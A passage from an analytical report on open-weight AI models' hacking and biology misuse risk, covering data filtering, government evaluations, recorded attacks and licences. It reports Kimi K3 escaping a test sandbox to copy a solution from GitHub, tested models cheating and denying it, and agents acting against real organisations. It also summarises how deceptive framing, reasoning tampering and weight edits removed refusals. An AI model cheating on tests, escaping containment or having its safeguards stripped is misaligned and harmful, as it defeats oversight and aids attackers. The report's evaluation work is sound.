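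If Moonshot means the frontier of open-weight models, it may have missed its aim. Even with the filter, K3.1 Pro did better on the internal test than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which was already strong for an open-weight model. According to NIST, the US standards agency, K3 got further through a simulated attack than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June. K3.1 Pro could therefore have raised the level of ability available to everyone, though this isn't certain because other developers released models between K3 and K3.1 Pro.

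Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as it had promised. Its comparison shows how the filter affected its own model, but not how quickly someone else could undo the effect. Infobae notes that the *South China Morning Post* raised the same doubt. Moonshot could resolve much of this doubt by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on hacking exercises and publishing how much training it took to get back to 90.5%.

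### Hy4

Tencent tried to train Hy4 to help defend computer systems but not attack them. It kept material on finding and fixing software flaws but left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems, according to Sunil and Baptista. It also left out material on penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its source code.

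Defenders do both. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 for reverse engineering after the July break-in. A security team in the same position might find Hy4 less helpful than GLM-5.2, although, as with Kimi, its general programming ability could make up for some of what Tencent removed.

Tencent's own security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign that it increased the risk of people getting help to break into software. Tencent also concluded that the model couldn't make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards* adds that Hy4 knows a lot of biology but is weaker than some leading models at designing open-ended experiments. This weakness is a less durable safeguard than missing knowledge, because developers are trying hard to make models better at this kind of planning.

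These statements are hard to assess because they came without scores like Moonshot's. Comparing Hy4 with an unfiltered version would show whether the filter worked or the model would have been weak at hacking anyway.

Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing hacking material strikes "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but isn't perfect. It costs little compared with training a large model, but its effectiveness is less clear, given how much ability K3.1 Pro kept.

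### Whether reasoning can recover what a filter removed

Thinking Machines hopes that filtering will work, but also raises perhaps the most important objection, that a model with good enough reasoning might work out the missing knowledge from what it still has. There is some evidence that this can happen. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research in which language models inferred general facts from pieces of information scattered through their training data. A filter that checks documents one at a time could let every piece through.

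The objection is weaker for biology than for hacking. A model might suggest ten plausible ways to carry out a difficult procedure, but only experiments would show which works. A novice without a good laboratory couldn't find out, and a skilled biologist who could needs the model's help less.

In software, a model can often test its guesses by writing an exploit, running it against a copy of the target program, seeing what went wrong and trying again within seconds. It can therefore learn by trial and error much of what was missing from its training data.

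*Deep Ignorance* can't show how much of the removed knowledge a strong model would recover, because its models were too small to reason well and were tested mostly on multiple-choice questions. A better test would be to train a model about as capable as K3.1 Pro on filtered data from the start, give it web search and plenty of time, and ask it to plan laboratory work for experts to assess. This would be expensive, but a company about to publish such a model has already paid for most of the training.

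## Independent tests and recorded misuse

Nearly all the independent evidence on open-weight models concerns hacking. A computer can check almost instantly whether an exploit works, but checking a model's advice on biology takes experts and sometimes a laboratory. Since June 2026, government institutes, a non-profit, several security companies and a rival developer have tested the leading Chinese models, and investigators have caught hackers using such models against real organisations.

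### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) contains the first government results on Kimi K3. It appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights, so the company could read the results before it gave up control of the model.

The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the institutes to a few tests. One was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and its fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can reach up to 16 milestones, from triggering the flaw to making the target run the attacker's code. Another was the 32-step attack that AISI had already used to test GLM-5.2, which takes place on a simulated company network of about 20 machines.

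The joint report gives exploit scores for K3 and GLM-5.2. The table's scores for US models come from CAISI's earlier *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which put Claude Opus 4.8 at 38%, GPT-5.5 at 41% and Mythos Preview at 57%. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in that assessment and 24% in the joint report, so small differences between scores from the two reports mean little.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Average step reached on the network, out of 32 |
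|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 17 |
| Most cyber-capable US models | 38% to 57% | 28.5 |

K3 never got a target to run the attacker's code, the last stage needed to take over a machine. The leading US models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On this evidence, K3 would be more useful for investigating a browser flaw than for turning it into a working attack without expert help.

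K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the best US models completed it six or seven times in ten. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, but the result shows that it can complete the attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody directs it to and gives it a way in. Their test network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real company might notice the first failed attempt. The test network's builders had also deliberately left a route through it.

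CAISI also places models on a single scale of cyber ability. The method assumes that a model's chance of success depends only on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. Each 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher should succeed about 91% of the time. K3's position is based only on ExploitBench, so it is much less certain than the positions of models scored on several tests.

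### What the server safeguards change

The institutes tested the US models with their server safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, so the table doesn't show the gap a criminal would find between K3 and a Claude subscription. K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the network. For somebody who can't get past Claude's filters, K3 may therefore well be the more useful model despite its lower scores.

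CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 comes closer to this practical comparison because its safeguard tests used the US models as the public gets them. The agency ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding filters, as a downloader would. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks. Those tasks involve much the same work without a stated criminal purpose, so GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what the work could be used for.

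GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI measured how much information the model gave but didn't check whether it was correct.

The model did better against *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it, although the closed US models resisted longer against attacks that CAISI's software developed for each model. This resistance protects users but not the victims of a malicious user.

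Z.ai reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2 to compare with these. It did claim that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI has a private test that developers can't train for, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

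The safety non-profit SaferAI reported a starker contrast in refusals. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks or its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. The result illustrates how much protection Anthropic's safeguards add, but similar refusals also hindered Hugging Face's investigators in July.

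Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, rated GLM-5.2's abilities more highly than CAISI did. Both found that it performed about as well as leading US models at investigating incidents or finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They may have tested easier work, since finding a flaw usually takes less skill than building a reliable exploit for it. Both companies sell security products, so they have some interest in the subject getting attention, though not in GLM-5.2 doing well.

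### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's red team

Z.ai trained the next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find vulnerabilities. It claimed a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which would put GLM-5.3 ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls.

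Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3. The company competes with Z.ai, campaigns for mandatory testing of powerful models, and was considering a stock-market listing at the time, so it had reasons to want the model to look dangerous and carelessly released. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do. They added that defenders can also benefit from its abilities.

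On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. These figures can't be compared directly with the 20 of 41 above because Anthropic counted attempts and the institutes counted flaws. Anthropic also ran 100 tasks from an internal test in which a model must seize control of a running program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

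The difference between four and six successes means almost nothing with numbers this small. Even four against zero would occur by chance about one time in eight if two models were equally good. The ExploitBench result is firmer evidence that GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview on this kind of task, about five months after Anthropic announced that model and restricted access to it.

Working with GLM-5.3, Anthropic's researchers found previously unknown flaws in a browser, which the model combined into a working exploit. In a separate trial, they gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws. It produced an exploit for $20.40, after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. The people who helped it were professionals, and an amateur might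 have needed much longer or failed.

#### Whether Z.ai's protections worked

According to Baptista and Chen of Reuters, Z.ai had said that it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and that it trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of that training come with the downloaded weights.

That remaining protection was weak. As released, GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models did, but a deceptive account of who was asking and why got past its refusals 64% of the time, and tampering with the start of its reasoning did so 92% of the time. When the researchers altered the weights to remove refusals, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of harmful requests and the Flash version 14%. The change left most of the model's normal abilities intact.

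Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks they tried failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Like DeepSeek's own comparison of R1 and Claude, this result shows what an attacker can get from each company, but not whose safety training is better. Tom's Hardware notes that running an altered copy of the full GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. Many more people can presumably run the smaller Flash version.

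Anthropic has a commercial interest, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation of its findings. CAISI provided some on 17 September, before Anthropic published, when it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who also works for a competitor, had warned in August that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* responds that such warnings may overstate the threat, because Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome on ExploitBench. That was a reasonable point about K3, but Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 are a reason not to apply it to open-weight models in general.

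A later test suggests that the gap has closed for simpler targets. In November the Israeli company A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several newly built web applications, so no model could have seen them in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, as did the best closed model in the test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The difference between 93% and 86% is one flaw out of 14, and the test did not include Anthropic's models.

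The prices differed much more. DeepSeek cost $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. These figures leave out part of the cost of a full scan, and A Security sells a system that runs on such models. But a more than tenfold difference matters to an attacker who wants to examine thousands of websites.

### Kimi K3 leaves its test environment

In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment for running untrusted software. AISI had developed the sandbox, and Frontier Security ran the test. K3 was supposed to solve a hacking exercise, but it got onto the internet, copied the solution from the code-sharing site GitHub and read it, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

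K3 didn't attack anybody, whereas in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer, their models broke into other organisations' systems. Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, reports that K3 seems to have used a gap in the way the environment was set up, and that AISI replied that whoever uses its framework is responsible for configuring it. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, nevertheless told Bloomberg that K3's lack of guardrails makes it "a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. The incident is weak evidence for that, because copying an answer from a public website takes little hacking skill. The institutes' scores are a much better measure of that skill.

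This behaviour isn't limited to K3 or to open-weight models. Every model that UK AISI has tested for cheating tried to cheat, and the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. UK AISI has also disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Cheating makes every score in this field a little less trustworthy, because a model can appear to have a skill when it has only found the answers.

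For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville searched Chinese laboratories' technical papers for similar incidents. The papers describe agents using network access that their sandboxes already allowed, and sometimes crashing internal systems. None reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or harming an outside organisation. But the companies chose which incidents to publish, and neither Chinese nor American law generally requires them to disclose any others to the public.

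In a November report that argues for building American alternatives, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. That is possible, since no test covers every situation, but the same would be true of an American model. In one case that looked suspicious, Qwen models contacted Alibaba's servers without permission. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that follow-up research suggests this was probably an accident.

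### Attacks on real organisations

The largest recorded case began on 17 October 2026. Vapor Panda, a hacking group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China, used DeepSeek against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American firms in the defence, semiconductor and nuclear sectors.

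The group ran the model inside ARTEX, a publicly available program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several agents. A person gave the instructions in Chinese. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said a human hacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026).

The number of these attacks that succeeded is less certain. CrowdStrike's report confirms that the hackers were active inside nine organisations. The company told the news site CyberScoop that they had got into about 140, but that figure includes cases in which it has only moderate confidence. CrowdStrike sells software for detecting such intrusions, so it has a commercial interest in a higher count.

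The case is also weaker evidence about open weights than it first appears, because accounts of the campaign identify the model as DeepSeek without establishing whether the group ran a downloaded copy or paid for a hosted service. If the group used DeepSeek's own service, the company failed to supervise it, since it could have monitored the requests and closed the account. The group also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike couldn't identify. ARTEX's documentation suggests it also works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

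Other attackers have also used ARTEX. Microsoft attributes a separate campaign to another China-aligned group, which in several cases went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Google's investigators have seen several groups use ARTEX since late August, including criminals who extort money, but have found no evidence of fully autonomous hacking. CrowdStrike describes an earlier ARTEX campaign, probably the work of one person in China, that stole data from South Korean financial organisations. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, as copies of a model's weights would after a similar withdrawal.

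CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October by the time it spoke to CyberScoop. The rise is probably real, although investigators also find more cases once they know what traces to look for.

Chinese hackers were using DeepSeek well before October. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company, obtained scripts and logs from Chinese government-affiliated groups that had used the model to look for targets and write exploits. TeamT5 said state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing work to AI, according to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. AI may not account for the whole increase, since these groups could have gained staff or received new orders in the same period.

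The hackers chose DeepSeek even though they could have downloaded a more capable model. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said they preferred it because it was "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". It was also cheap to run. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for them. But this was in August, only weeks after Moonshot published K3's weights, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that K3 doesn't appeal to hackers.

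### Misuse of closed models, and why it is easier to count

Attackers also use closed models. TeamT5 found Chinese groups using Claude Code and ChatGPT. The security company CyCraft found that a small Chinese business selling hacking software had asked ChatGPT for help decrypting an employee's stolen messages during an attack on a Western think tank. Anthropic has published cases in which people used its models for surveillance and developing conventional weapons.

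Counting published cases could easily make closed models look more dangerous than open ones, because developers of closed models keep records of what users ask, search them and publish some of what they find. When Anthropic looked for cases where Claude had broken into outside systems during tests, it first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Although Anthropic had full access to the records, that search missed a set of transcripts in which it later found a fourth. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The incidents were accidents, many of them in its own staff's work. Nobody could search every computer that runs a copy of GLM-5.3 in this way.

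When attackers use a downloaded model, investigators usually have to work backwards from the victim. A compromised server may hold the attackers' commands, but those rarely show which model wrote them. In the cases above, investigators learned about the model because they obtained the attackers' own material. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts between the operator and the agents, and CyCraft found thousands of screenshots on a shared drive that the hackers had left public. More careful attackers don't appear in the record unless they use a closed model and its developer notices them.

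Even lawful use is hard to measure. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is difficult to track. Without knowing total use, nobody can calculate what share is harmful or compare it with the share for a hosted model.

Since 2025, China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Z.ai once kept a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, which was one of the few records outsiders had of what the model was doing in practice. According to Colville, Z.ai later took the list down and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

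### Whether these releases added little risk

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker at hacking than the best closed models, but it improved on what people could already download, beating GLM-5.2 on both of the institutes' tests.

GLM-5.3 did better than K3 in Anthropic's tests a few weeks later. In November 2025, CAISI had found Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time. A developer could have called any one of these increases modest, but in under a year they together brought open-weight models roughly to Mythos Preview's level at building browser exploits.

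The record of misuse doesn't show how much harm any of these releases caused. Vapor Panda had been breaking into government and energy organisations since 2021, long before it had ARTEX, and would presumably have attacked some of the same targets without DeepSeek. The difference seems to be that it could attack more targets at once. The preference for DeepSeek suggests that price and weak refusals matter as much to working hackers as small gains in benchmark scores. If so, a cheap model of moderate ability could add more risk than a stronger one that few people can afford to run.

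There is hardly any independent evidence on whether open-weight models would help somebody make a biological weapon. CAISI and SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 answers questions that closed models refuse, but neither result shows whether those answers would be useful for making one. An outside team could find out more by removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 or K3 and having specialists assess its laboratory plans, as OpenAI partly did with gpt-oss.

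## What developers have released, withheld and licensed

Developers of strong open-weight models now usually sell access to a new model first and publish the weights days or weeks later. Some published one flagship in 2026 and kept the next private. The table lists the main releases between August 2025 and December 2026 in order of launch. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail, and "own" means the developer wrote the licence.

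| Model | Developer | Hosted access | Weights | Licence | Safety results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, US | August 2025 | August 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Yes, including tests of retrained versions |
| Muse Spark | Meta, US | April 2026 | No | None | – |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek, China | April 2026 | April 2026 | MIT | By Concordia AI, November 2026 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba, China | May 2026 | No | None | – |
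| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | 13 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | MIT | Not by Z.ai; CAISI tested it |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | Mid-July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | Own | Hacking tests by UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines, US | – | 15 July 2026 | – | Conclusions without scores |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba, China | July 2026 | Release announced in July 2026 | – | – |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta, US | – | August 2026 | – | – |
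| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | 14 August 2026 | 25 or 28 August 2026 | Own, close to MIT | Hacking ability only |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 6 October 2026 | 29 October 2026 | Own | Hacking ability and refusal rate |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | – | Hacking ability with and without filtering |
| Hy4 | Tencent, China | 4 November 2026 | Preview on 29 August; final version promised | – | Conclusions; full report promised |
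| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba, China | 11 November 2026 | No | None | No model card at launch |
| GLM-5.4 | Z.ai, China | 23 November 2026 | Promised, no date | None yet | Evaluation unfinished at launch |

Most of the dates for Chinese models come from Willison, who keeps running notes on them. Accounts differ on when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The Italian IT company noze gives 25 August in *GLM-5.3*, while Cornelißen (2026), also titled *GLM-5.3*, gives 28 August. Both could be right if Z.ai uploaded the files a few days before making them public.

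Several of these companies have published weights only since 2025. Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun started with closed models and switched to open ones after DeepSeek's R1 attracted wide attention that January, according to Interconnects (2025), a newsletter about open models. MiniMax still kept its image and video models closed. Companies that opened their models because a rival had benefited from doing so could close them again for equally practical reasons.

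### Meta sells its largest model and gives away a small one

Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 but released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model a year later. In July 2026 it released Muse Spark 1.1 at a lower price than its competitors' models. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes this as the start of a price war. In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a small model.

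Revenue explains this sequence best. A company can't charge much for a model that others can host from the same weights, and Meta began selling access to Muse Spark about three months after launching it. Safety concerns may have contributed, but Meta doesn't appear to have named any dangerous ability as its reason for keeping the model closed. It did so despite the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which encouraged companies to publish weights.

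### How Alibaba closed, opened and closed its flagship

Alibaba's Qwen is the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, but Alibaba began keeping its top Qwen models closed in late 2025. It did the same with Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026 and charged API customers $7.50 per million output tokens, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7 Max Challenges Google for Third Place*. Alibaba most likely kept these models closed so that it could sell access to them. The practice began months before the AI break-ins of summer 2026 and before the Chinese government proposed export controls, so neither can have caused it.

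In July Alibaba changed its mind and announced that it would publish the 2.4 trillion weights of Qwen3.8-Max. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom Willison cites, suspected that Alibaba was influenced by a recent speech in which Xi Jinping spoke of a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source". Meinhardt and colleagues had cautioned in December 2025 that government support for open weights might not last, and after the speech the staff of ChinaTalk debated whether it would in *Kimi and Xi*.

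Thompson's explanation fits the dates, but so does competition from Moonshot, which had unveiled Kimi K3 only days earlier and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. If Alibaba had kept Qwen3.8-Max closed, developers who wanted a very large Chinese model on their own servers would have gone to Moonshot. Safety concerns are a poor explanation for the change, since Alibaba was opening a newer and presumably stronger model than the one it had closed two months before.

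Alibaba previewed its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, on 11 November and launched the final version five days later, without releasing the weights either time. Alibaba promised in its press release, quoted in TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026), that smaller open-weight Qwen4 models would follow "soon", but gave no sizes, licence or date.

Alibaba filtered some of the training data for Qwen4-Max to remove offensive hacking skills and added protections against help with CBRN weapons, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. These precautions don't explain why Alibaba didn't publish the weights, since Moonshot took similar precautions against hacking with K3.1 Pro and published that model's weights twelve days before Qwen4-Max came out. Filtering is also most useful for a model that people can download, so Alibaba may have done it partly with the smaller Qwen4 models in mind.

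Ding and Anderson report that the draft export rules of October could restrict the deployment abroad of models the authorities consider "world-leading". Alibaba still offers Qwen4-Max in the United States, Germany and Japan, among other places, according to Exame's *Alibaba lança Qwen4-Max, nova IA que interpreta imagens e vídeos* (2026). If the rules took effect, Alibaba could switch off those services but couldn't recall released weights, so the draft may be another reason it has withheld the model's weights.

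A revenue motive fits more of Alibaba's release decisions than safety or government pressure does, because it also explains the closed models of late 2025 and May 2026. Alibaba plans to have 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 and needs customers to use them. If revenue is the motive, July was an exception, and either Xi's speech or Kimi K3 explains it.

Alibaba also published smaller models during this period, including Qwen 3.8 27B, which it released in August under Apache 2.0. Artificial Analysis gave the model 52 on its general index, one point less than GLM-5.2. Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion weights and runs on a good laptop, while GLM-5.2 has 753 billion. Keeping the largest model closed and publishing the small ones protects income well, but it is a poor way to limit danger because criminals can run a small, capable model cheaply and in private.

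### How Z.ai's delays grew longer

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 three days after giving it to subscribers. It published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web. Beijing's city government praised the release in *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* and noted that anyone could download the weights and use them commercially.

Z.ai was more careful two months later, when it launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at hacking. Z.ai writes in its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), that this ability had developed "faster than we expected". Although Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, the largest gains came in exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-building tasks, it solved 105 within the shorter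 of two time limits, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2.

Z.ai achieved all this by further training the base model behind GLM-5.2. Somebody else with enough computing power and similar methods could in principle have trained the published GLM-5.2 in the same direction. Z.ai's results are therefore a good measure of how far a model's hacking ability can rise after its release.

Z.ai also gave defenders a head start by letting selected security partners use the model in controlled settings and offering to scan open-source projects for bugs, Axios reports. It had worked with Chinese security teams to find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects and was notifying those projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Only 53 of the flaws were public at launch.

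Maintainers had only two weeks to fix the rest before the weights came out, while security researchers commonly give them 90 days before publishing a flaw. Many of these flaws were probably still unfixed at release, and anyone could then use GLM-5.3 to look for them.

Safety is still the best explanation for this delay. Z.ai named the danger and warned the people affected, and the delay gave it at most two weeks of exclusive sales. The government's updated safety framework and draft export rules came out too late to have prompted the delay. But Z.ai announced a release date before it had finished testing, so it probably expected to release the model whatever the tests found. In its model card, Z.ai presents the hacking scores as achievements, alongside the programming scores, and includes no results on refusals or misuse.

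Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 to subscribers of its coding service on 23 November and said the weights would follow after "safety hardening", but gave no date. It also kept the model off its regular API until the safety evaluation was complete, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*.

Xataka thinks the real reason is money, since Z.ai used free weights to become known and can now charge. The financial company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with GLM-5.3 on its own servers. If it wants GLM-5.4, it has to subscribe or wait. The lack of an API complicates this argument, because a company that only wanted more income would sell access to as many customers as possible. A chip shortage could explain the missing API. Xataka reports that GLM-5.4 produces up to 200 tokens a second at quiet times but only 70 to 80 at busy ones.

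A serious safety concern doesn't fit perfectly either, because subscribers could use the model before the evaluation ended. That was less risky than publishing the weights, though. Government pressure is more plausible than it was in August, because the launch came the month after the draft export rules. The timing is consistent with all three motives, and Z.ai may well have had more than one.

### Moonshot's routine and Tencent's change of course

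Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro twelve days after it opened the API, and those of K3 after a similar interval. It announced each deadline at launch. The delay looks routine, since Moonshot applied it to both models but is known to have restricted hacking ability only in K3.1 Pro. It gives Moonshot a short period as the only seller and early customers time to find faults. In K3's case, it also let UK AISI and CAISI publish their results before the weights were released.

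On 29 August, Tencent published the 770 billion weights of Hy4 Preview. When it launched the finished Hy4 on 4 November, it withheld the weights, citing safety, although anyone could already have downloaded the preview. Tencent left hacking material out of Hy4's training, but it isn't clear whether it had done the same for the preview. If it hadn't, the withheld model may have been safer than the preview.

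The timing suggests that government signals mattered more to Tencent than to Z.ai. Tencent published the preview after the summer's break-ins and Z.ai's delay, so neither had made it hesitate. The draft export rules came out between the preview and the finished model, as did Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3, which may also have had some influence. Revenue is a weak explanation, because Tencent earns most of its money outside AI.

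### What the licences require

A licence sets the terms for using downloaded weights. The MIT licence, which covers GLM-5.2, and Apache 2.0, which covers gpt-oss, let anyone use, change and sell the model for any purpose, as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also lets them use the developer's relevant patents.

Permissive licences were normal among Chinese developers by 2025, when Interconnects called Tencent's strict ones unusual. In 2026 Tencent loosened its terms and released Hy3, Hy4's predecessor, under Apache 2.0, while Moonshot and Z.ai tightened theirs.

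Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added one condition to the MIT text. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2". The K3 licence has a similar rule, and a much stricter one for "Model as a Service" businesses, roughly companies that sell direct access to models. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

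That threshold counts all of the group's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. A cloud company with sales of $50 million would need an agreement even if hosting K3 brought in only $10,000. A start-up with sales of $5 million could host K3 without an agreement, and a bank of any size could run it for its own staff without one. On the day of the release, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's price. The similar prices could result from the licence limiting competition among hosts, or from the cost of running such a large model.

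Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 is almost identical to the MIT licence, but it requires any hosting business whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion in twelve months to pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works, according to noze. The review could reduce harm, since the largest cloud companies reach the most users. But those companies already have large security teams, and the rule exempts the small hosts that are least likely to monitor their customers. It also lets Z.ai delay some of its biggest competitors, including Alibaba.

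The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a standard MIT licence, which doesn't require anyone to undergo a review. By 2 September, people had downloaded it almost five times as often as the full model.

Meta's Llama licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and a separate policy banned uses such as making weapons or malware.

| Licence | Condition | What it mainly protects |
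|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | Credit for the developer |
| Llama | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need permission | Income |
| Llama | No use for weapons, malware and other listed harms | The public, if users obey |
| Kimi K3 | Hosting businesses with group revenue over $20 million a year need a separate agreement | Income |
| Kimi K3 | Very large products must display the name | Reputation |
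| GLM-5.3 | Hosting businesses with group revenue over $10 billion a year need a security review | Possibly the public, and Z.ai's position against large rivals |
| Mistral Large 4 | Companies need a separate agreement to offer the model as a service | Income |

### Whether a licence can stop a malicious user

A licence is unlikely to deter someone who is willing to break hacking laws. To enforce its terms, the developer must identify the user and sue in a country whose courts will act. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese army adapted a Llama model for military use, although Meta's terms forbade it. Meta called the use unauthorised but couldn't take the model back.

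Licences work better on companies with something to lose, and a large cloud provider will usually obey one. Few criminals own the hardware to run a model the size of K3 at a useful speed, so many would have to rent access from a host. A developer could therefore reduce some misuse of its largest models with a licence that requires hosts to monitor requests and ban abusive customers.

None of the conditions in the table explicitly requires this. Moonshot could require it in its separate agreements and Z.ai in its reviews, but neither appears to have said that it does. Such a term also wouldn't affect models that people can run at home, like Qwen 3.8 27B. And a developer can't add conditions to a version it has already published under MIT, so GLM-5.2 stays available on those terms.

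### How many models come with published safety results

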